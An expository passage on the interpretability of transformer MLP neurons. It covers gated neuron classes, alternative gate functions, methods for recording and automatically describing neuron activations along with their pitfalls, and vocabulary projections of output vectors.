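| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 192,377 (54.6%) |

Suppose a direction in the stream represents "the next word is *review*". In the simplest enrichment neuron, all three vectors lie along that direction, so when the stream contains it, the neuron adds more of it. A depletion neuron removes some of it.

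In a conditional enrichment neuron, the up and output vectors lie along the *review* direction, but the gate vector reads something else, such as whether a verb should come next. When the gate reading is positive, the neuron amplifies the input's component along the *review* direction. It adds to that direction if the up reading is positive and subtracts from it if the up reading is negative. A conditional depletion neuron shrinks the component whether the up reading is positive or negative.

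In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output vectors lie along the *review* direction, and the up vector points in a different direction. If *review* is present, the neuron adds or subtracts it in proportion to the up reading. An orthogonal output neuron writes along a direction that neither of its input vectors reads.

The early-middle layers of all 12 models have many conditional enrichment neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction they also read, and this share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In the last few layers, the neurons that write along a direction they read are more often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models also have a large group of conditional depletion neurons a little earlier.

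Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early layers add ideas related to what the stream already contains, such as adding "Dublin" when it contains "Ireland", while the last layers remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. This is a hypothesis, since they did not switch any neurons off to test it.

### Double checking

In most of the neurons, the gate vector and the up vector are nearly perpendicular. In several such neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined closely, both vectors seemed to detect the same thing, even though one might expect nearly perpendicular vectors to detect unrelated things. They call this double checking.

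This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly close in direction to a third. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these as its gate and up vectors responds strongly to inputs along (1, 1). An input along (1, 0) gives an up reading of zero, so the neuron outputs zero however long the input is.

This makes the neuron more selective. With a ReLU gate, if both vectors were (1, 0), the activation would be positive for every input with a positive first coordinate, half of the plane. With perpendicular vectors, it is positive only when both coordinates are positive, a quarter of the plane. A SiLU gate also produces weak positive activations when both coordinates are negative.

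One neuron in OLMo-7B raises the probability of "there" after phrases such as "here or". Its gate and up vectors have a cosine similarity of only −0.03, but "here" is the top token for both. Another neuron promotes "these" when words like "nowadays" are plausible, apparently because of the phrase "these days". Both of its input vectors detect such words and the absence of "these".

The evidence for double checking comes from a few neurons like these. Gerstner and Schütze selected them from the last layers because their output vectors pointed clearly to particular tokens. They acknowledge that this could be called cherry-picking. The small cosines across the whole model add little evidence, since any two unrelated vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

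### What the classes can't show

The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gerstner and Schütze partly acknowledge. Among their examples, a neuron for "review" counts as enrichment because its gate and output vectors have a cosine of 0.505. A similar neuron for "well" has a cosine of 0.41 and so counts as conditional enrichment, although both of its input vectors detect "well". A cutoff of 0.4 would put both neurons in the same class.

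The name "orthogonal output" is also misleading for many neurons. Random vectors of width 4,096 typically have cosines around 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates a strong relationship, but the classification treats it as zero. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted the cosines, they found no cluster of neurons around zero. Many "orthogonal" neurons belonged to the same cluster as the conditional enrichment neurons but fell below the cutoff. Very few neurons had cosines close to 1 or −1, so most write something related to what they read rather than a copy of it. The gradual shift from positive to negative cosines across layers is better supported than the size of any class.

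A deeper problem is that the classes describe what a neuron does when its gate reading is positive. When the reading is slightly negative, SiLU makes the gate's value negative, and conditional enrichment and conditional depletion swap roles. This may happen often, since Gerstner and Schütze found that OLMo-7B neurons with a higher cosine between their up and output vectors had positive gate readings less often. The neurons whose weights look most like enrichment therefore have negative gate readings more often, and then they weakly do the opposite.

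In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) avoid this problem by measuring, on real text, which direction in the stream raises each neuron's activation, then comparing the average of that direction with the neuron's output vector. They worked mainly with ungated GELU models that they trained themselves. In the largest, with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to, up from half before training. This is very different from gated models, where enrichment dominates the early-middle layers.

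The two methods also disagree about a gated model. In OLMo-1B, Oh and colleagues found that the sixteen strongest neurons in each layer tend to oppose what they read, except in the last layer, where they reinforce it. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern in Gerstner and Schütze's median cosines. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing sixteen neurons with the median of a whole layer. Negative gate values could also reverse the direction a neuron responds to on average, which can't be seen from the weights alone. Until someone compares the two measures neuron by neuron, it is risky to conclude from the cosines that early layers mostly amplify what is already in the stream.

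### Does the shape of the gate matter?

In Shazeer's experiment, gates with ReLU, GELU, SiLU and no function finished within 0.015 of one another. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) compared ReLU, GELU and SiLU gates in a design that uses masks to save weights. The SiLU gate learned fastest and the ReLU gate slowest, but average accuracy with the ReLU gate was still comparable to that of an ordinary SwiGLU layer.

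The gate's shape can also be learned. In *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Sui and colleagues (2026) had each neuron learn how the sharpness of its SiLU gate should depend on the router's score for its expert. This raised the average score over 22 tests in mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 28 layers.

They also found that in ordinary SwiGLU experts, many gate vectors became partly aligned with the vector that the router uses to score their expert. This happened within the first few hundred training steps, and the average cosines peaked between 0.2 and 0.4. Tokens that reach an expert tend to have a positive component along the router's vector. That component shifts the gate readings up or down, much as a bias would, and shifts them further for tokens with a higher router score.

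For large positive readings, SiLU(g) nearly equals g, so the gate's value has no upper limit. If both readings double, the activation roughly quadruples, and when both are 10, it is about 100. Some developers clamp the values in SwiGLU layers to keep them from growing too large during training.

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether a gate needs to be able to grow without limit. Their alternative, MemGLU, replaces SiLU with

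c × tanh(g) / cosh(g)

This gate rises to a peak at g = 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, so a neuron with a very large gate reading is almost off. The constant c makes the gate's typical size match SiLU's at the start of training. In the larger of the two models, c is 0.70, so the gate's value peaks at 0.35 and falls to 0.07 at g = 3, where SiLU gives 2.86.

They trained three pairs of models at each of two sizes. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same data. The table gives the average loss on held-out text.

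| Parameters | SwiGLU | MemGLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 5.727 | 5.720 | −0.11% |
| 30 million | 3.554 | 3.558 | +0.12% |

MemGLU did slightly better in all three pairs at the smaller size and slightly worse in all three at the larger size. So small models can do almost equally well with a gate that closes again at high readings.

Models trained with SwiGLU do depend on the large values, however. In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for about 55% of the total squared activation. Ge and colleagues changed the gate above 0.88 in the trained models, without further training, and measured how much the loss rose.

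| Gate's value above a reading of 0.88 | Rise in loss, 9 million | Rise in loss, 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Faded towards zero | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Set to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

In the MemGLU models, about 4% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they contributed less than 9% of the squared activation. The two kinds of model reach almost the same loss even though they use their neurons quite differently. So a trained model's reliance on a particular kind of activation is poor evidence that models need it.

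The experiment changes the negative side of the gate as well as the positive side. MemGLU is symmetric, so a gate reading of −0.88 gives a value as large as a reading of 0.88 does, but negative. Double negatives are therefore as strong as double positives in a MemGLU neuron, and this extra freedom might make up for the loss of large positive values. A gate that kept SiLU's negative side and closed only the positive one would be a cleaner test. The models are also tiny, and MemGLU went from slightly better to slightly worse as they grew, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model with billions of parameters could work without SwiGLU's large values.

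## How neuron activations are recorded and described

A neuron's weights determine how it would respond to any input, but not which inputs it receives in practice. To find out, researchers run a large collection of text, called a corpus, through the model and record the neuron's activations. They then look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common.

### Recording activations

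Researchers record activations just before W_out, which in a gated model means after the multiplication. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, they can copy these values with a hook, a function that runs each time the model reaches a chosen point.

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Cut the corpus into short texts.
2. Run each text through the model and read off every neuron's activation at every token.
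3. For each neuron, keep the texts with the highest activations and the texts with the lowest.
4. Add all the activations, including the unremarkable ones, to a histogram.

Storing every activation would take too much space. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so at two bytes per activation a single token produces about 0.9 megabytes, and a billion tokens would produce more than 900 terabytes. A list of the 20 texts that activate a neuron most and a histogram of its activations stay the same size however long the corpus is.

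Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce recorded neuron activations in this way from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Their corpus combined a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. Each input had at most 95 tokens, 30 of which were the fixed opening of every Llama chat. They ranked texts by a neuron's highest activation at any token.

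In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) ranked texts of 512 tokens by their average activation rather than their maximum. The two rankings can differ. If a neuron has an activation of 10 at one token and zero at the other 511, its average is about 0.02. A text with a steady activation of 0.1 would rank higher by average but far lower by maximum.

For ReLU neurons, recording only whether each neuron fired can be enough. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this for Meta's OPT models. They loaded one layer at a time onto a single graphics card, which let them study a model with 66 billion parameters.

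Several websites let people browse the results. Neuroscope shows the strongest examples for neurons in a number of older models, and Transluce published its examples and descriptions for Llama. GLUScope, which displays the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, is for gated neurons. Neuronpedia covers newer models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, though many of its releases contain sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. A typical Neuronpedia page gives an automatic description, how often the feature is active, and the tokens whose logits it raises and lowers most. One page draws on 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a feature active on one token in a million would appear there about three times.

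### Patterns in the strongest examples

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave feedforward layers a name that many papers still use. A key-value memory is an older neural network design that compares the input with a list of keys, turns the results into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the matching values. A feedforward layer does almost the same, except that its weights don't have to sum to one. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had pointed out the similarity in 2019, but Geva and colleagues went on to examine what the keys respond to.

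"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. The researchers computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They then picked 10 random neurons per layer and collected the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 prefixes.

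The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, the prefixes that most strongly activated one neuron in the first layer all ended in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, patterns based on topic or meaning were more common, and one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

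A second experiment supported the difference between layers. Geva and colleagues took the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons and removed one token from each prefix. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers, as we would expect if those neurons depend less on the last token.

However, three matches out of 25 is a low threshold, and only one person judged each neuron. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also fits poorly with the idea that each key corresponds to one pattern. The comparison with memories is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

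### Starting from a property of the text

Researchers can also choose a property first and then look for a neuron that detects it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with sparse probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the text, such as its language, from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use only k neurons. With k = 1, it uses the single neuron that best predicts the property.

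*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses probes to test for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It grades the probes by precision, the share of flagged cases that have the property, and recall, the share of cases with the property that the probe flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

Some single neurons detected a specific context very well. One responded to French text. Another, in the model with one billion parameters, fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting such a neuron to zero mainly harmed the model's predictions in the matching context. In the smallest model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average, compared with only 0.2% in the largest.

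Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the French neuron detects only French, because it also fires on French names in other languages and might respond to something too rare to appear in their sample. Many of the neurons for programming languages don't activate inside comments, so "Go code" would be slightly too broad a description.

A neuron can also score high as a detector of one feature and still activate mostly on something else. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of all its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The probe's test data contained titles and random other tokens, and so few of those other tokens were headings that mistakes on them hardly affected the score.

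Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find many neurons that seemed to detect two-word phrases such as "social security" almost perfectly. These neurons did not fire when either word appeared without the other. On a wider range of text, though, they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Because three of the "social security" neurons had different unrelated triggers, adding up their activations separated the phrase from nearly everything else. The superposition hypothesis predicts this pattern, at least for early layers, where the team found most of these neurons.

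### Neurons for tokens, neurons for positions, and silent neurons

Voita and colleagues counted when OPT's ReLU neurons fired rather than looking for particular properties. This is enough to identify some simple kinds of neuron without anyone reading examples.

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero throughout over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead. They are concentrated in the first half of the network, and larger models have more of them. The T5 layer that Li and colleagues examined had no dead neurons.

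Dead neurons may just be very selective, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. If a neuron doesn't fire in 20 million tokens, we can be fairly confident that it fires on fewer than about one token in 7 million of similar text, but it could still fire hundreds of times in a corpus of billions of tokens.

Other neurons detect particular tokens. To qualify as a token detector, a neuron had to meet these conditions:

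- Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
- The neuron fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears.
- The tokens that pass the second condition together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model has 5,351 token-detecting neurons. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a space in front. No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together detect more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers didn't.

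For a few neurons, firing depends mostly on a token's position and little on the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron fires, which is zero when position doesn't help predict firing. They selected neurons with a value above 0.05. For comparison, a neuron that fires at every position in the first half of a text and nowhere in the second half has a value of 0.69, using natural logarithms. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of the selected neurons together cover all 2,048 positions.

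Voita and colleagues point out that positional neurons don't fit the idea that every key matches a pattern in the text. These neurons are also easy to miss, because the passages that activate them most strongly would look unrelated, and a researcher who records texts of 95 tokens can't discover a neuron that fires only after position 1,000.

### How the strongest examples mislead

A pattern in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may come from the corpus more than from the neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with four collections of sentences. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence, so they belong to the residual stream, not a feedforward layer. The table describes the sentences that activate coordinate 221 most strongly in three of the collections.

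| Source of the sentences | What the strongest ones have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Each set alone would suggest a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated. Across 25 coordinates, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

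They also looked at random directions in the same space. Two people judged each set of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a clear pattern was not evidence that a coordinate was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to one another, and so similar, whether or not the direction is meaningful.

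Feedforward neurons have privileged axes, so they may compare more favorably with random directions than BERT's coordinates did. But their apparent meaning can still depend on the corpus. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". Over a run of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples could easily mistake the neuron for a detector of "Schönheit", the German word for beauty.

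Twenty examples are a tiny sample. A neuron that fires on 1% of 10 billion tokens fires 100 million times, so the top 20 are one firing in five million. Weaker firings can matter too. Choi and colleagues noticed that when a neuron contributes heavily to a particular output, its activation is often below the range from which they took their examples. Anthropic's team had similar doubts after publishing its ratings of SoLU neurons.

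A simple way to check what a neuron responds to is to average its activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. The averages showed that most of them responded to all kinds of words about the sport, and that the supposed hockey neuron responded to Canada.

Researchers also often ignore negative activations. This loses little in GPT-2, because GELU's negative values are small. In a gated model, it can discard half of what a neuron does, and which half is arbitrary, because training could equally have given the activations the opposite sign. Kopf and colleagues use only positive activations, even for Llama, which is gated.

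Choi and colleagues keep separate examples for a neuron's positive and negative activations. One of their Llama neurons is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on places around Seattle and the Pacific Northwest. With only one set of examples, the neuron would appear to respond to a single region.

### Explain, simulate, score

At two minutes per neuron, one person would need more than 10,000 hours to read examples for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, in a three-step method.

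1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives texts with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the description and a text without activations, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means that the predicted activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and an unhelpful description scores about 0. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the descriptions were based on the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most strongly. The researchers often scored descriptions on a mix of strongly activating and random texts, because most neurons fire so rarely that random texts alone would contain few activations to predict.

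The scores were low, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, well under 1% of the total, and that most of these were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those of human contractors, and scores fell in later layers and in larger models. Stronger explainer models produced better descriptions, so the low scores were partly due to the explainer model.

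The choice to describe individual neurons may also have played a part. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for combinations of neurons, called directions, that were easy to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to raise the score but did not adjust the neurons.

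The researchers also devised a stricter score, which uses the model's output:

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) measures how much the model's predictions change when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) measures how much they change when the neuron's average activation is used instead. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Computing this score takes far more computation than computing the correlation between simulated and real activations, so Bills and colleagues relied mainly on correlation after finding that the two measures roughly agreed.

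Correlation scoring is known to favour broad descriptions. EleutherAI, which has built an open-source system for describing features, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, but it can still score highly because most of the scoring texts are ones that activate the feature, so they contain few other uses of "stop".

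OpenAI notes that these descriptions leave out a neuron's effects on the rest of the model, so even a description with a perfect score would explain only part of what the neuron does.

### Testing the descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of GPT-4's descriptions in two ways. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

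The first test checks whether the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for phrases the neuron fired on and asked the model whether each one fitted the description.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, but only 50% of the phrases they fired on fit. The F1 score was 0.56. One neuron described as detecting days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

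Descriptions with these errors could still score highly because an error lowers the score only if the scoring texts expose it. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score falls only if the scoring texts include "2001". The original method used five strong examples and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that one of the five random texts does. Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so it did not help distinguish good descriptions from bad ones within this group.

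The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had based its descriptions on the strongest activations. Some of the errors may be weak firings that have little effect on the model. But when Huang and colleagues let a simple classifier choose each neuron's threshold, the F1 score rose only to 0.60.

Their second test is causal. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers also run "The year after 2000 is", copy a neuron's activation from that run into the first, and let the model finish. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They use similar tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each task, they copy the activations of a growing share of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose descriptions best match the concept.

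Changing neurons chosen by their descriptions altered the answer about as often as changing neurons chosen at random. Only the descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens worked much better, so the poor results came from the descriptions rather than the neurons. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way produced 80% of the full effect, but that is still more than a thousand neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

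This is strong evidence against using those descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence on whether good descriptions are possible, since the test covered one method on one model from 2019.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the words "related to". Another common form is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

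### A model trained to describe neurons

Choi and colleagues kept the three steps but trained models for them. They replaced the long lists of tokens and activations with ordinary text, putting brackets around the tokens that activated the neuron most, and they asked for many descriptions instead of one. A neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B shows why asking repeatedly helps.

| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
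|---|---|
| Official or technical terms | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, such as A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

To choose among candidate descriptions cheaply, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict a neuron's activations from a description. They then collected 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best ones. For every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, they used the fine-tuned model to write 25 descriptions of the positive activations and 25 of the negative activations, and kept the best of each. The whole process cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

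On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the authors, had the same examples, and could try out descriptions on the scoring model.

The scoring model was trained on descriptions similar to the automatic ones, which could have favored the automatic descriptions. When a Llama model without this training did the scoring, both scores fell, but the automatic descriptions stayed slightly ahead, at 0.38 to 0.34. The describer therefore seems about as good as a person who spends three or four minutes on a neuron, which is a modest standard.

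Part of the apparent increase from 0.151 to 0.61 comes from changes in the model, the text and the scoring method. The scores also have the same weakness as before, because each test set contained the 20 strongest examples and only five random texts. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and such a test set would usually miss this kind of error.

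### More than one description per neuron

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, any single short description will be either vague or incomplete. Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, therefore produces five descriptions per neuron. It takes 1,000 texts spread evenly across the top 1% of the neuron's activations, whereas earlier methods took only the strongest. A second model turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning, a standard algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters, and a language model describes each cluster.

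To test a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the neuron activates more strongly on one of these texts than on a random text, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | not available |
| Output-Centric, which also uses the neuron's effect on the output | not available | 0.55 |
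| PRISM, average of the five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of the five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last row, but it compares the best of five attempts with a single attempt. With ten test texts and 1,000 random ones, the best of five meaningless descriptions would by chance score about 0.61 on average, if the activations on different texts were independent. The result for GPT-2 XL is well above that. For Llama, the average description is barely better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.55. Ignoring Llama's negative activations may be part of the reason.

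PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are. Seven people rated this similarity for eight neurons and autoencoder features, and their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's measurements. PRISM produced very different descriptions for one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning.

PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a neuron with one meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. One language model writes down everything that might explain the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and a second splits this into single conditions. The system groups similar conditions, then revises each group's description over about five rounds, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback. The table gives the ranges across four layers of each model.

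| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting improved the score in every layer, by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Some improvement was to be expected, since the rewriting is designed specifically to raise the score. The main comparison is with the same system without rewriting, so it doesn't show how much it helps to have several descriptions of a neuron.

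The number of meanings is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues count groups of phrases that a language model wrote about the strongest examples, so the count depends partly on how many possibilities the model lists and how finely the system groups them. Llama's neurons may really respond to twice as many things as Gemma's, but the counting method could also explain some of the difference. The 3.6 patterns per neuron that Geva and colleagues found also depend on what their annotators counted as separate patterns.

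A description can score well without fully explaining what a neuron responds to. *DUNE* (2026) describes a method that splits a neuron into smaller units, each with a narrower range of triggers. One neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. An automatic description of the whole neuron had already scored 0.93, but the method divided the neuron into 24 units.

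## What a neuron adds to the model's output

Researchers can also study a neuron by working out which tokens its output vector makes more or less likely. They don't need a corpus for this, because the output vector is part of the model's weights.

### Reading an output vector as a list of tokens

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix W_U,

w_out W_U

gives one number per token. Before the final normalisation, this is how much each unit of activation changes the token's logit. Geva and colleagues used this projection in 2022 to argue that output vectors raise the probability of a small set of related tokens, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) recount in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*.

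In the toy layer, neuron A has the output vector (0, −0.4, 1) and an activation of 2.5. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Column of W_U | Projection | Times the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, −1, 1) | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| puppy | (1, −0.5, 1) | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| the | (1, 1, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| tax | (0, 1, −1) | −1.4 | −3.5 |

Neuron A raises the logits of the two words for dogs and lowers the logit of "tax". After A's output is added, the stream is (0.5, 0, 1.5), with a root mean square of 0.91. The final normalisation divides the stream by this value, which increases A's contribution to the logit of "dog" to 3.8. The other contributions grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

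Only differences between tokens matter. A neuron that raised all four logits by 3 would have no effect on the probabilities.

A gated neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list when its activation is negative, so someone who reads only the top of the list could get the neuron's role backwards.

### Why the projection works best in late layers

The output of a neuron in the last layer goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding, so the projection captures nearly all of the neuron's effect. In a 32-layer model, a neuron in layer 5 has the same direct path to the logits, but its output also feeds into 27 later blocks, which may cancel it or add something else in response. The projection doesn't include these indirect effects.

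The direction an early neuron writes along may also have little to do with any token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer can store a concept along any direction that suits later computation, and that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. For example, an early neuron might mark the subject of a sentence as plural for a later attention head to use, yet its list of tokens could look like nonsense.

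For this reason, Avrahamy and colleagues studied layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the residual stream is better aligned with the unembedding. They could also include layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so even an early neuron has a readable projection if it reads or writes a token's embedding.

### The few neurons that recur across models

There is little point in cataloguing neurons' roles unless the same roles recur across training runs. For their work on universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues used five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely. For GPT-2 medium, this meant comparing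 about 39 billion pairs of neurons.

A search that large finds fairly high correlations by chance, so they repeated it after randomly rotating each layer's activations in the other models, which mixes the neurons together. They then subtracted the average best correlation found this way from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

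Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Models that also differ in their training data or design would presumably share even fewer. But the method looks for one-to-one matches, so it misses a function that a single neuron performs in one model and several neurons perform together in another.

A neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in the others, at a similar depth. Universal neurons have long weight vectors and strongly negative biases compared with the rest of their layer. They rarely fire, but when they do, their pre-activations can be very high. Other neurons' pre-activations mostly follow a bell curve.

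Many universal neurons have a clear trigger, such as a particular word, a comma in the previous token, a position in the text or a topic. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Some triggers have many near-duplicate neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text.

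### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Projecting neurons' output vectors onto the vocabulary reveals three common patterns, which can be recognised from the shape of the distribution of scores across all tokens. The distribution has high kurtosis when a few tokens have extreme scores, positive skew when its long tail is on the high side, and negative skew when the tail is on the low side.

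| Family | Scores across the vocabulary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are often years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't |

Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these families. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them near the end. The pattern was almost identical in all five versions of GPT-2 medium. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result. They use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the pattern probably isn't caused by GPT-2 using one matrix for both. The order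 also fits the cosines that Gerstner and Schütze measured in gated models, where the last layers tend to remove what they read.

Surprisingly, a suppression neuron that lowers the logits of years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine to give a better-calibrated estimate. This is a reasonable interpretation of the firing patterns, but they didn't test it by changing the neurons.

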